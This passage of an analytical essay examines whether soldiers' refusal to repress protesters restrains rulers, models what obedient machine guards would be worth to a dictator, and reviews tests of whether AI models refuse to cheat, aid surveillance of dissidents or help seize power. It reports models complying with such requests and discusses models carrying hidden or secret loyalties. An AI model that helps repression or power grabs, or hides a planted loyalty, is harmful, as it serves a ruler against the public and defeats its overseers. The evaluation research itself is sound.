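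Stephan and Chenoweth had predicted that nonviolent campaigns would cause more defections than violent ones, because soldiers have less to fear from unarmed people. They estimated that the odds of defection were about 50% higher in nonviolent campaigns, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Eight years later, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) wrote in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that nonviolent tactics were much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection.

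Part of the disagreement comes from counting different kinds of defection together. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated them and found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, to criticize the regime or speak up for the opposition, and to withdraw their support. Desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Leipzig's police in 1989 and Syria's conscripts in 2024 fit this pattern. Doing nothing is much safer when facing an unarmed crowd than an armed enemy. Peaceful protesters should therefore hope mainly that soldiers do nothing, which may be enough.

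### Rival forces, favoured groups and foreigners

Rulers can influence in advance whether their soldiers will shoot. Grewal reviews the research on how coup-proofing affects an army's response to a mass uprising. An army filled with the ruler's own ethnic or religious group tends to defend him against everyone else. An army tends to abandon him if he neglects it and builds up militias or paramilitary forces against it, which researchers call counterbalancing. Grewal cites several scholars, including Erica De Bruin, who link counterbalancing to defection. An army whose loyalty he buys with money and influence may defend him or abandon him, because the generals get most of the benefits and have to guess whether their men will follow them.

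A rival force may therefore protect a ruler from his army while making the army less useful against a crowd. According to Dworschak, earlier studies by Dahl and by Lutscher showed that counterbalancing causes frustration, poor oversight and ineffectiveness, and so leads to more defections. Dworschak attributes these problems to the motive of preventing a coup rather than to the number of forces. Many countries have separate forces for riots and wars for reasons unrelated to coups. If each force is trained and equipped for its own task, its members have fewer grievances and unrest is less likely to escalate, so they should defect less. Dworschak's statistical tests support this. However, a ruler's motives are hard to observe, and the same riot police can both control crowds and guard against the army.

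Rival forces can also provoke the coup they are supposed to prevent. In 1965 Algeria's president, Ahmed Ben Bella, threatened to balance the army with popular militias, and the army deposed him. In early 1992 an Islamist party was about to win Algeria's parliamentary election. The army cancelled the election because it feared that the party might purge senior officers or replace the army with a militia. The civil war that followed killed more than 200,000 people. These cases make it less surprising that, as Albrecht found, coup-proofed rulers in the region still faced a high risk of coups.

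Some ways of keeping forces loyal can also deter uprisings from starting. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that dictators who personally control their security forces are less likely to face a major nonviolent uprising, and that their forces are more likely to repress one if it comes. *The dictator's legionnaires* makes a similar argument about foreign recruits, on the grounds that they are loyal to whoever hired them. Its tests, which cover 1946 to 2010, support the claim that foreigners in the armed forces hinder coups and deter mass uprisings, though rulers who can afford foreign soldiers may differ in other ways that keep them safe. A count of refusals would miss any uprising that such forces deterred.

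### What soldiers say they would do

Sharan Grewal surveyed Algerian soldiers when they might really have been ordered to repress protests. Algerians marched every Friday from February 2019 until the pandemic lockdown of March 2020, first against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, whom the army forced out in April 2019, and then for a complete change of the system. Grewal could not feasibly survey soldiers in person, so he advertised an academic survey on Facebook. Almost 4,000 people who completed it said they had served. He dropped those who gave no rank, contradicted themselves or wrongly answered whether a sergeant outranks a corporal. About a third of the remaining 2,235 were on active duty.

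He asked whether the military would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. Of the respondents, 73.5 percent expected refusal, 10.5 percent expected obedience, and the rest were neutral. He deliberately did not ask what they would do themselves, because soldiers may not want to admit that they would disobey an order or hurt protesters, and because what they do depends partly on what they expect from others. The 73.5 percent therefore measures what soldiers expected of the military, not how many would refuse themselves, but it suggests that an Algerian soldier who wanted to refuse would not have expected to be alone.

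Grewal showed some respondents a true statement about the protests or foreign reactions to them before they answered. Each group had about 330 people, and a control group saw no statement. He also compared respondents by what they already believed.

| Statement shown or belief held | Expected restraint by the military |
|---|---|
| Shown: protesters chant that the army and the people are brothers | Up about 10 points among conscripts, down about 8 among volunteers |
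| Shown: the opposition wants democratic control of the armed forces | Down among officers, no change among soldiers |
| Shown: Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, is concerned about the protests | Down about 7 points |
| Shown: the United Nations supports the protests | No change |
| Believed: the protests are completely nonviolent | Up about 10 points, and about 35 among senior officers |
| Believed: the army's 1992 coup was wrong | Up about 5 points, only among those old enough to remember the civil war |

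The 35-point figure is shaky. The sample included only 70 senior officers, and if they resembled the other respondents, only about ten of them saw any violence in the protests. Officers who favoured a crackdown may also have been more likely to see violence. The experiments are more reliable on cause because they randomly assigned what each participant read. They show that the same opposition can make conscripts more reluctant to crack down by calling them brothers and make officers more willing by threatening the officers' power.

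Brookings' *Algeria's Uprising* (2019), an early report on the survey, found that soldiers and junior officers largely shared the protesters' demands, while senior officers were more resistant. The report predicted that the protesters would eventually clash with all ranks over the military's political and economic privileges. Soldiers can refuse to shoot protesters and still oppose demands that threaten their own benefits, such as pensions.

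The regular army never faced the marchers, so nobody learned whether the 73.5 percent were right. The police arrested hundreds of people, mostly away from the protests. Algeria's army had killed hundreds when it crushed riots in 1988, which suggests that an army's tendency to refuse isn't fixed.

Grewal also asked 72 retired senior officers in Tunisia how they would respond to an order to fire on protesters. As he explains in Good Authority, officers from the neglected interior, where many protests begin, were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters as officers from the coast. Officers who wanted more political influence were also more inclined to defect. Retired officers risk little by saying they would defect, but Tunisia's army did something similar in 2017. President Beji Caid Essebsi publicly asked the army to defend an oil site from protesters, and ten days later it let the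 protesters in to shut down the pump. Essebsi led a new democracy, so this refusal did not restrain a dictator.

Carpenter and Santoso (2025), in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, polled 818 active-duty troops in June 2025, the month President Donald Trump deployed troops to Los Angeles. Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order". Another 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment. The remaining 80 percent are the four in five in the title. Asked for examples of orders they would disobey, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians unprompted.

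Troops answered differently when asked about specific orders. Of those who had not yet answered questions about unlawful orders, 69 percent said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56 percent of those who had. If the first group was typical, about half of its members recognized a duty to disobey some orders but would still have dropped the bomb. Depending on the order, between a third and a half of the troops said they would disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city.

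Such a large gap between the principle and the example is a reason not to treat either number as a forecast. A few survey questions moved the answer by 13 points, and a commander can persuade soldiers much more strongly than that. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter herself calls it "a murkier question" whether the troops would really disobey.

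Higher-ranking American officers seem willing to resist civilians on other grounds. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, at three US war colleges. The questions covered morally objectionable orders, and a large majority of respondents rejected the idea that civilians have an authoritative "right to be wrong" about war and peace. The respondents were 18.4 percent of the students, and officers with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

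Surveys may overstate refusal, because a soldier who tells a pollster that he would refuse does not risk being court-martialed or shot. Under a dictatorship they could understate it, since a man who plans to refuse has good reason to hide it. Real orders are also less clear than survey questions. Commanders describe protesters as looters or terrorists, and Grewal notes that any violence in the crowd helps them do so. American troops must refuse unlawful orders, but they can face a court-martial for refusing a lawful one, and a president with a compliant legislature can make many orders lawful. Shulkitas (2026) writes in *The Discipline of Refusal* that military doctrine clearly requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

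Some refusal would also be hard to recognize. Troops in Carpenter and Santoso's survey imagined disobeying by asking questions, creating diversions, deserting or "becoming violently ill". Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases, which found that disobedience by some troops, even when indirect, makes it easier for others to disobey, and that open refusal is the most effective. A soldier who feigns illness may avoid violating his conscience without showing other soldiers that they could refuse too.

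### How large the check is

Stephan and Chenoweth's figures allow a rough estimate of how much defections matter. In their data, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and security forces defected in 52 percent of the successful ones. Out of every 100 campaigns, then, about 28 succeeded with defections and 25 without. If all 28 would have failed without defections, the success rate would drop from 53 percent to 25 percent. If the soldiers in all 28 were only joining a side that would have won anyway, the rate would not change. The true effect probably lies between these extremes.

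Both numbers have problems. The list over-represents large, mature campaigns because those crushed at the start leave few records, so 53 percent overstates how often protesters succeed. Some rulers who gave way without any defections may have done so because they expected them, as Ben Ali perhaps did. If the forces had been certain to shoot, those campaigns might also have failed, and many people would never have joined them.

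Decisive confrontations are also rare. An essay on Saylor Academy's website counts forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, in which nonviolent mass protests threatened a dictator and the military decided whether the regime survived. That is about one every 21 months worldwide. Protesters usually face police, and Grewal notes that police regularly agree to repress, while armies' responses vary much more.

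A ruler can also tolerate a good deal of reluctance if he can tell who is reluctant. If half of an army of 100,000 would refuse to shoot and he needs 5,000 men, he still has ten willing men for every one he needs. He has to find them and keep them together, which is roughly what Iran does by vetting the Basij. High rates of refusal constrain him mainly when he needs too many people to be selective, or when he doesn't know whom to trust.

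Automated enforcement should therefore be compared with the forces a ruler would otherwise send, not with an army certain to refuse. Machines that never refused would have changed little in Tehran in January 2026, where the forces fired anyway. They could have changed a great deal in Algeria in 2019, if the generals had wanted a crackdown and doubted their conscripts. The older ways of getting obedient forces also have drawbacks that machines might avoid. A neglected army resents its rivals, a threatened one may stage a coup, and a ruler's own sect may be too small to police the country. Automation would most benefit rulers who have not been able to overcome these limits, including elected presidents whose soldiers come from the whole population.

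## The argument that machines end the dependence, and the replies

Until now, a ruler who doubted his soldiers could only look for other soldiers. In a 2016 essay for the blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, considered what would happen if weapons could replace the soldiers. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerned war, but Roff argued that authoritarian governments would have strong reasons to buy them for use at home.

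Roff started from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. A ruler who governs by violence has to keep the people who carry it out satisfied, and Roff calls people corruptible, insincere, jealous and fickle. He would not have to pay weapons, and if he connected them to systems that track people's faces, movements and online activity, he might frighten the rest of his coalition into supporting him instead of paying it.

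In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that governments serve people's interests because they have always needed people in order to function. Security forces connect a government to its people in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers could overthrow it or stand by while others did. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organization. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both connections while making the forces much more powerful.

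Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same point in an essay that Magee quotes, saying that today's dictatorships are "limited in how repressive they can be" because they need humans to carry out their orders. According to The Decoder, Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that they leave too few "fingers on the button".

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

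1. A ruler who relies on force has needed many people to use it for him.
2. Those people can refuse or change sides, so he has to pay them, and he has to avoid orders they would not carry out.
3. Machines could do their work without wanting anything for themselves or objecting to any order.
4. A ruler with enough of these machines could therefore stop paying for loyalty and give orders that soldiers would have refused.
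5. Unless something else restrains him, he could then treat the public as badly as he liked.

Such machines could also help someone seize power. A plotter today has to recruit officers, any of whom might report him. If machines did the fighting, he would only need to control the machines, and his job might already give him that control.

Automation could end rulers' dependence on soldiers and police even if nobody adopts it for that purpose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because machines are faster and possibly cheaper, and because falling behind a rival would look irresponsible. It suggests that each country might be safest if it insisted that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. That would be an unusual aim for arms control, since each side would be protecting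 the ability of the other's soldiers to disobey.

### What machine guards would be worth to a ruler

A small change adds machines to Dragu and Przeworski's model of secret police, which does not include them. The calculations that follow extend the model and are not the researchers' own results.

In the original, a ruler with wealth of 1 spends a third of it on protection, gives his agents a third of the rest to keep them honest, survives one time in three and expects 4/27, or about 0.148. Machines with no interests of their own would divert nothing, so he could offer them no share. If he spends B on them, he survives with probability B and keeps 1 − B. His expected payoff is

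B(1 − B),

which is highest at B = 1/2. He then survives half the time and expects 1/4, about 69 percent more than before. The agents, who used to expect 2/27, get nothing.

Most of the ruler's gain comes from surviving more often. He used to promise his agents two-ninths of his wealth. He now spends three-quarters of that money on more protection and keeps the rest.

Machines would be worth even more to a ruler whose agents take bribes, if the bribes are large enough. In the appendix to *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski prove that the opportunity for bribery does not harm the ruler as long as agents gain no more than two-thirds of a unit in bribes for each unit they divert. Above that level, his expected payoff falls. When agents gain a full unit for each unit diverted, machine guards would double both his payoff and his chance of survival.

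Partial automation is harder to work out. Suppose people still handle a fraction h of the protection and can divert only the part they handle, which is hB. It would be natural to expect their pay to shrink along with their work, but it stays the same for a long time. As long as their share s is smaller than B, they gain by diverting the first unit, however little they could divert altogether. The ruler's best choice is therefore either to pay them in full, with s = B, or to pay them nothing and let them take what they can. If people handle less than half the work and he pays them nothing, they take all of hB, and he expects

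(1 − h)B × (1 − hB) × (1 − B).

When machines handle half the protection, the most the ruler can get without paying in full is 0.096, so he goes on paying in full. When they handle 70 percent, he can get 0.150, slightly more than the 0.148 he gets by paying in full. He stops paying in full once machines handle a little over 69 percent.

| Handled by machines | Spent on protection | People's share of the rest | Diverted | Chance ruler survives | Ruler expects | People expect |
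|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 69% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| 70% | 0.46 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.181 | 0.019 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.214 | 0.011 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

At the point where the ruler stops paying, he gains almost nothing, but the people who still work for him lose about two-thirds of what they expected. His chance of survival falls slightly because they now steal everything they can.

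This sudden drop depends on the assumption that the machines keep working while the people around them steal. If the machines are instead useless without their operators, then diverting a tenth of the money meant for the operators' work stops a tenth of the entire force. When people do a tenth of the work, each unit they steal removes ten units of protection. They fall if the ruler falls, so they have good reason to be careful, and a share of hB is enough to keep them honest. Their pay then declines gradually. When people handle 30 percent of the work, the ruler gives them about 14 percent of what is left after protection and expects 0.214, compared with 0.150 in the table. He therefore does better with operators whose theft could ruin him than with operators whose theft does limited damage.

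The ruler does better in this calculation only because it assumes the operators can steal but cannot strike, refuse an order or take over the machines. It therefore covers what he must pay his enforcers, but not their power to check him. It also assumes that money spent on machines buys him as much protection as the same amount spent on people, and that his opponents gain nothing from the new technology.

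Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model technology that can help both a ruler and the people organizing against him. The machine-guard calculation can be crudely adjusted to include the help to his opponents. If their technology made each unit of protection 41 percent less effective, the ruler's expected payoff would fall from 1/4 to about 4/27, leaving him no better off than with human guards and no new technology on either side.

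### Operators, engineers and suppliers

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines may come to depend on the technicians who maintain them. China's leaders had sixteen days to replace General Xu Qinxian in 1989, but a ruler might have only an hour to replace engineers who walked out while a crowd was approaching the palace, if no one else understood the system.

A reader's comment below Roff's essay anticipates this reply. Even if riot-control robots still needed a lot of remote supervision, the operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and digital records would let their superiors watch them more closely. The operators could also work unarmed in a small number of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could control many of them. For example, 500 operators might work in five buildings with twenty armed guards each. The ruler would then need only a hundred men he really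 trusted, and most rulers could find that many among their relatives and old comrades.

The commenter adds that robots could put down protests without creating powerful symbols. A frightened policeman may shoot to save himself, while a robot can take a beating and use less lethal force. If robots disperse a crowd without killing anyone, soldiers have less reason to change sides and other citizens have less reason to join the next march. Fewer protesters would also die, which would be an improvement if nothing else changed.

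But nobody guards the hundred armed loyalists, just as nobody guarded the mamelukes in Hume's example. Whether they are cheap depends on what they could seize. Acemoglu and colleagues give a formula for the wage that keeps soldiers from attempting a coup. With the numbers used earlier, a hundred soldiers whose coup would have a 30 percent chance of success cost the ruler 144 in total. Suppose machines replace ninety of them, and the remaining ten could seize power just as easily by taking over the machines. Each of the ten could then hope for ten times as much from a coup, because fewer people would share the proceeds. Each would need a wage of 8.73 to stay loyal, or about 87 for all ten. The ruler would have cut his force by 90 percent but his wage bill by only 39 percent.

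Cutting the force further would hardly help. Even a single remaining soldier would cost about 82 if he had the same three-in-ten chance of a successful coup. But if close supervision reduced that chance to one in a hundred, the ten would cost less than 12 in total. A ruler who wants to stop paying for loyalty therefore has to make sure that the remaining people cannot take the machines, for instance by requiring several people in different places to approve any change to the machines' orders. Automation that only reduces the number of people would mostly shift the money to fewer of them. In a country like Iran, a few commanders could end up with what conglomerates, militias and police now share.

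AI could also take over much of the technicians' work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. If AI systems can write the software, diagnose faults and plan the supply of spare parts, a ruler needs fewer engineers for the same reason that he needs fewer soldiers. The reply that rulers would still depend on technicians is therefore a good one while automation is partial, but it weakens as automation continues. A ruler who imports his machines would still depend on a foreign supplier, but the supplier would answer to its own government and shareholders, who don't have to live under the ruler's police.

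The existing forces might also move against the ruler before machines replace them. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends Bueno de Mesquita's theory to cover how unsure a ruler's inner circle is about keeping its places, both under the present ruler and after a coup. That uncertainty could matter a great deal while a ruler is automating. Suppose a general's position is worth 10 to him, and he expects an even chance of getting a similar one after a successful coup. If his present position is safe, he compares 10 with 5 and stays loyal. If he comes to believe that the ruler has an even chance of discarding him once the machines arrive, he compares 5 with 5, and a plotter could win him over with a small promise. The Algerian army deposed Ben Bella in 1965 when he threatened to counterbalance it with militias. Robots would be a worse threat, since an officer can at least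 hope to command a militia.

A careful ruler could reduce this danger. He could buy surveillance systems first and use them to watch his officers. He could introduce armed machines as a way to keep soldiers out of danger, which many soldiers would welcome. He could also keep paying everyone as before until the machines were ready. In the table above, the people's official share stays at a third until machines handle more than two-thirds of the work, so they couldn't tell from their pay that they were being replaced. But officers could still see how many robots he had, and he would probably be in the most danger just before he no longer needed them.

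### Whether machines would be loyal

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal philosopher Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He says such states control people by threatening them and by appealing to loyalty, honour and sacrifice. Neither method works on an AI agent, because nobody can try or imprison it and "machine loyalty" only simulates the human kind. If it acts against the regime, it may copy itself or move abroad, out of reach.

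But threats and appeals to honour are ways of managing people who have aims of their own. If an AI system reliably did what its owner wanted, he would not need it to feel loyalty and would have no reason to punish it. Veitch's stronger point is that autonomous systems may develop in ways their owners neither predicted nor wanted. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this when they write that, "if successfully controlled", AI officials do not build independent power bases or challenge authority on grounds of conviction.

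The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar argument in *Nexus* (2024), according to a review in the Deccan Herald. A surveillance system powerful enough to make resistance impossible would also be powerful enough to harm the autocrat if it acted against his interests, so relying on it instead of armed people would leave him with a similar risk.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that a regime would find permanent loyalty much easier to secure from AI than from people. A regime can hardly guarantee that its human supporters will never waver, and the original soldiers of a revolution grow old and have sons who may not share their beliefs. With AI, the regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model, which would not change over time, and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

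Copying a model would also copy any flaw in it. If one soldier in a hundred is disloyal, a ruler with 50,000 soldiers has 500 traitors, whom the others can usually contain. If he instead uses 50,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious hidden flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are disloyal, and otherwise none are. The flaw might arise by accident in training, or an engineer who helped build the model could have made it secretly loyal to himself or to a foreign government. Testing the model before copying it would help, but the ruler would have to trust whoever did the testing.

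How much this should worry a ruler depends on how good his human guards are. If the mach-guard calculation includes a chance q that the machines fail completely or turn on him, whatever he spends, his payoff drops to (1 − q)/4, and he prefers machines to human guards as long as q is below about 41 percent. He would accept so high a risk because the human guards in the model keep him in power only one time in three. A ruler with devoted guards, like the Asads in the 1980s, would want much more reliable machines before replacing them, while one who expects his army to desert him soon might accept almost any risk of failure.

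A ruler who has replaced his soldiers would also have fewer people to call on if the machines turned against him. He could have human guards and machines watch each other for a while, much as rival forces do under coup-proofing, but he would still need to pay the guards and keep them loyal.

Unreliable machines may restrain a ruler without protecting the public. Soldiers who refuse to shoot often do so because they object to the order itself, as Xu did. A machine that fails at random is as likely to fail during a flood rescue as during a massacre, and one with aims of its own might be worse for the crowd than for the ruler. Designers could deliberately build AI systems that refuse to fire on crowds, but a ruler who buys machines to avoid refusal would have little reason to choose them.

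### The public's labour and taxes

Even a ruler with perfectly obedient machines may need the public for other things. Kulveit and colleagues list the public's roles as workers, taxpayers and recruits, and note that governments keep order and collect taxes mainly because most people comply voluntarily. A ruler who can clear protesters from any square still has to get nurses, electricians and tax accountants to come to work. Forcing someone to design a good bridge is much harder than forcing someone to dig ditches under guard.

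The need for recruits has benefited far more people than the recruits themselves, including schoolchildren and voters. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that states' reliance on their citizens helped make governments more inclusive. On this account, a state that wanted a motivated army drawn from the whole population had a reason to educate people and give them political rights. Automated armies would remove that reason, a loss that can't be measured by soldiers' pay alone.

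Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, a rentier state. Its rulers depend less on taxing their citizens, so citizens have less leverage over them. The rulers can also spend the income on keeping the army and the social elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect if it does most of the work and its owners pay most of the taxes. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, governments would lose much of their financial interest in whether people were healthy, educated or willing to work.

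Whether this reply holds therefore depends on whether enforcement or the economy is automated first. If enforcement is automated first, workers can still strike after soldiers have lost the power to refuse orders, and a ruler who treats workers too badly becomes poor. If the economy is automated first, soldiers may be the last people the ruler depends on, and they would have good reason to demand more. AI good enough to replace soldiers could probably replace many workers too, so the public may not keep much economic leverage for long after machines take over policing. But the two changes need not happen together, because a factory owner wants machines that are cheaper than workers, while a frightened ruler may buy armed robots even if they cost more than soldiers.

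A rich oil state that does not need its citizens' taxes may still give them free hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with such states is about how much citizens can demand, so it leaves open what a ruler would choose to do when nobody can make him do anything.

### Where the saved money goes

In the machine-guard calculation, the ruler spends most of the saved rents on more protection and keeps the rest. He gives nothing to the public because the model includes no public and assumes that he cares only about his own wealth. A real ruler could hoard the money, fight a war with it, build a new capital or double the pensions. The argument that machines end the dependence shows that one reason to share has gone. His choice then depends on what he wants and on who else can still constrain him.

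The public has little reason to regret the end of many of these payments. Machines that did not extort shopkeepers would leave them with more money, at least until the ruler raised their taxes. A ruler who no longer had to satisfy his soldiers could treat the public worse than they did, but he could also treat it better, which some rulers have wanted to do but their guards would not allow. The emperor Pertinax, who stopped his guards from plundering, and Cuba's President Gómez, who vetoed a bill that favoured his army, might both have lasted longer with machines as guards.

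If AI made the economy much larger, he could also make people well off with less generosity. If output grew fiftyfold, 2 percent of it would equal everything the country produces today. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a basic income while steadily losing influence over what the economy produces. From the outside, such a state might look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and petty corruption.

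Rulers may not be so generous. Some of what they now give civilians is meant to prevent unrest, and a ruler who can put down unrest cheaply has less need to prevent it with subsidies. Roff expects such a ruler to intimidate supporters he would once have rewarded. Dictators are also unrepresentative of people in general, since many of them rose to power by eliminating rivals. But a ruler who enjoys being admired, believes in a religion that requires charity or cares about his country may give a good deal when giving costs him little. Nobody has good evidence on how rulers would behave with such machines, because no ruler has ever had them.

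*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control will follow. Someone who predicts either has to explain how the power comes to be used harmfully and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The argument about machine guards partly explains why correction would fail, because soldiers' refusal to follow orders is one of those ways. It does not explain how the power comes to be used harmfully, which depends on the ruler.

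Even a generous ruler's gifts to citizens would be less secure than a soldier's pay, because he would not need the citizens. They could rely only on his promise, like the soldiers under a new democracy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. He could change his mind, and if he died, his successor would inherit the machines without any obligation to the public.

AI might make such promises easier to keep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make strong commitments that last indefinitely. A ruler could in principle set up his machines to protect a citizens' fund from everyone, including himself and his heirs. He could also bind the country to his own rule the same way. He would have to choose while he still controlled the machines, and the public would have its best chance of influencing his choice while he still needed people to build them.

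## Whether AI systems refuse such orders, and proposals to make them

Machines would end a ruler's dependence on soldiers only if they carried out the orders that soldiers refuse. Some AI systems refuse requests because their developers train them to. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have told these models to cheat, to help spy on dissidents and to help one group take power from another, and have counted how often they refused.

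### Cheating on someone else's behalf

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their task, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number, so they can profit from lying without being caught. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

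The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarizes a study in which nearly all the human and machine agents followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In a second task, the agents declared someone else's income, and a 35 percent tax on it went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26 percent of the fully dishonest instructions in that task, and GPT-4 with 61 percent.

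The people who refused gave up their bonus. The researchers also gave people the instructions meant for machines and machines those meant for people, and the gap remained. Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. On the die task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do. How the models failed may be more informative. Köbis and colleagues note that models of that generation already had strong, if imperfect, safeguards against hate speech and advice on committing crimes. They had few against lying about a die roll. Reminding them that dishonesty violates fairness helped somewhat, but explicitly forbidding them to misreport die rolls worked best. A person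 who objects to cheating doesn't need a separate rule about dice, but if a model refuses mainly what its developers thought to forbid, it may give a ruler considerable help with orders they didn't foresee.

Delegating to a machine also affected how honest participants were. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll. About 15 percent were honest when they instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from cheating without asking for it. But when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating on the die task from machines as from other people.

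A ruler who relies on human police has to tell someone to clear a square by force, or at least hint at it, and that person might later testify against him. An automated system could let him choose a setting for "public order" instead. But the system might also record his choice, and the researchers point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

### Requests to help a dictator

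*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, tested requests closer to the orders a ruler might give. Its 138 scenarios were based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a surveillance system, spreading disinformation and finding critics to target. In March 2026 Hall gave the scenarios to five models, at six levels of difficulty, and had other AI models score the answers from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the model had refused or resisted the harmful part of the request.

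Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. GPT-5.4 declined to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organizers. DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorized protests. All the models resisted less when the purpose of a request was less explicit, and they complied almost every time at the hardest level.

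Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since adopted the test under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", according to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter. Hall reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. He also wrote that Anthropic was using the test for training as well as evaluation, which makes a good score less convincing, because a model can learn the particular scenarios. He wants new scenarios that developers have not seen.

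A later version of the test withheld its scenarios. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the results for 20 models from Hall's public leaderboard on July 20, 2026.

| Model | Developer | Share of 103 scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 86.4% |
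| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on these scenarios by two out of 103, a difference too small to be meaningful. The copy may be unreliable, because the same article reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request, which cannot be true of a model that resisted nothing.

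If the totals are roughly right, neither a model's country of origin nor its developer determines whether it will help a dictator. Meta made one of the two most resistant models and the least resistant one, and the scores of the two Chinese developers' models differ by nearly 80 points. Developers can clearly train models to refuse such requests. But a ruler needs only one good enough model that will help him, and he can download DeepSeek's models and Llama and run them on his own computers, where the developers can neither watch him nor cut him off.

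### Requests to take power from others

For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 requests in which a user wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it from someone else, in everyday and political settings, from the workplace to diplomacy. They added 192 requests that shifted nobody's power but were of a kind that models often decline, and sent all of them to 12 American and 12 Chinese models.

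The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce another's power without gaining any, and 23.6 percent of requests to take power from another. The last figure is six points higher than the sum of the first two, so something about taking power, beyond one side's gain and the other's loss, seems to make the models refuse more often. They also refused more often when more people stood to lose power, rejecting 13.8 percent of requests to take it from an individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a society.

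These models therefore helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a whole society. The requests involved no harmful or illegal methods, and wanting power that others now hold is not wrong in itself. An opposition party, for example, wants such power when it asks for help winning an election. The figures show that the models' responses depend on the scale of what a user wants, but they don't measure how often the models would help with a coup.

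To act as a check on a ruler, a soldier has to treat powerful people differently from everyone else. In their tests of AI models, Martorell and colleagues varied whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant. The models refused dominant users slightly more often when the researchers pooled all the requests about power, but the researchers could not detect a difference for power grabs alone. They also made the models answer without reasoning first. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning first made refusals less common on average.

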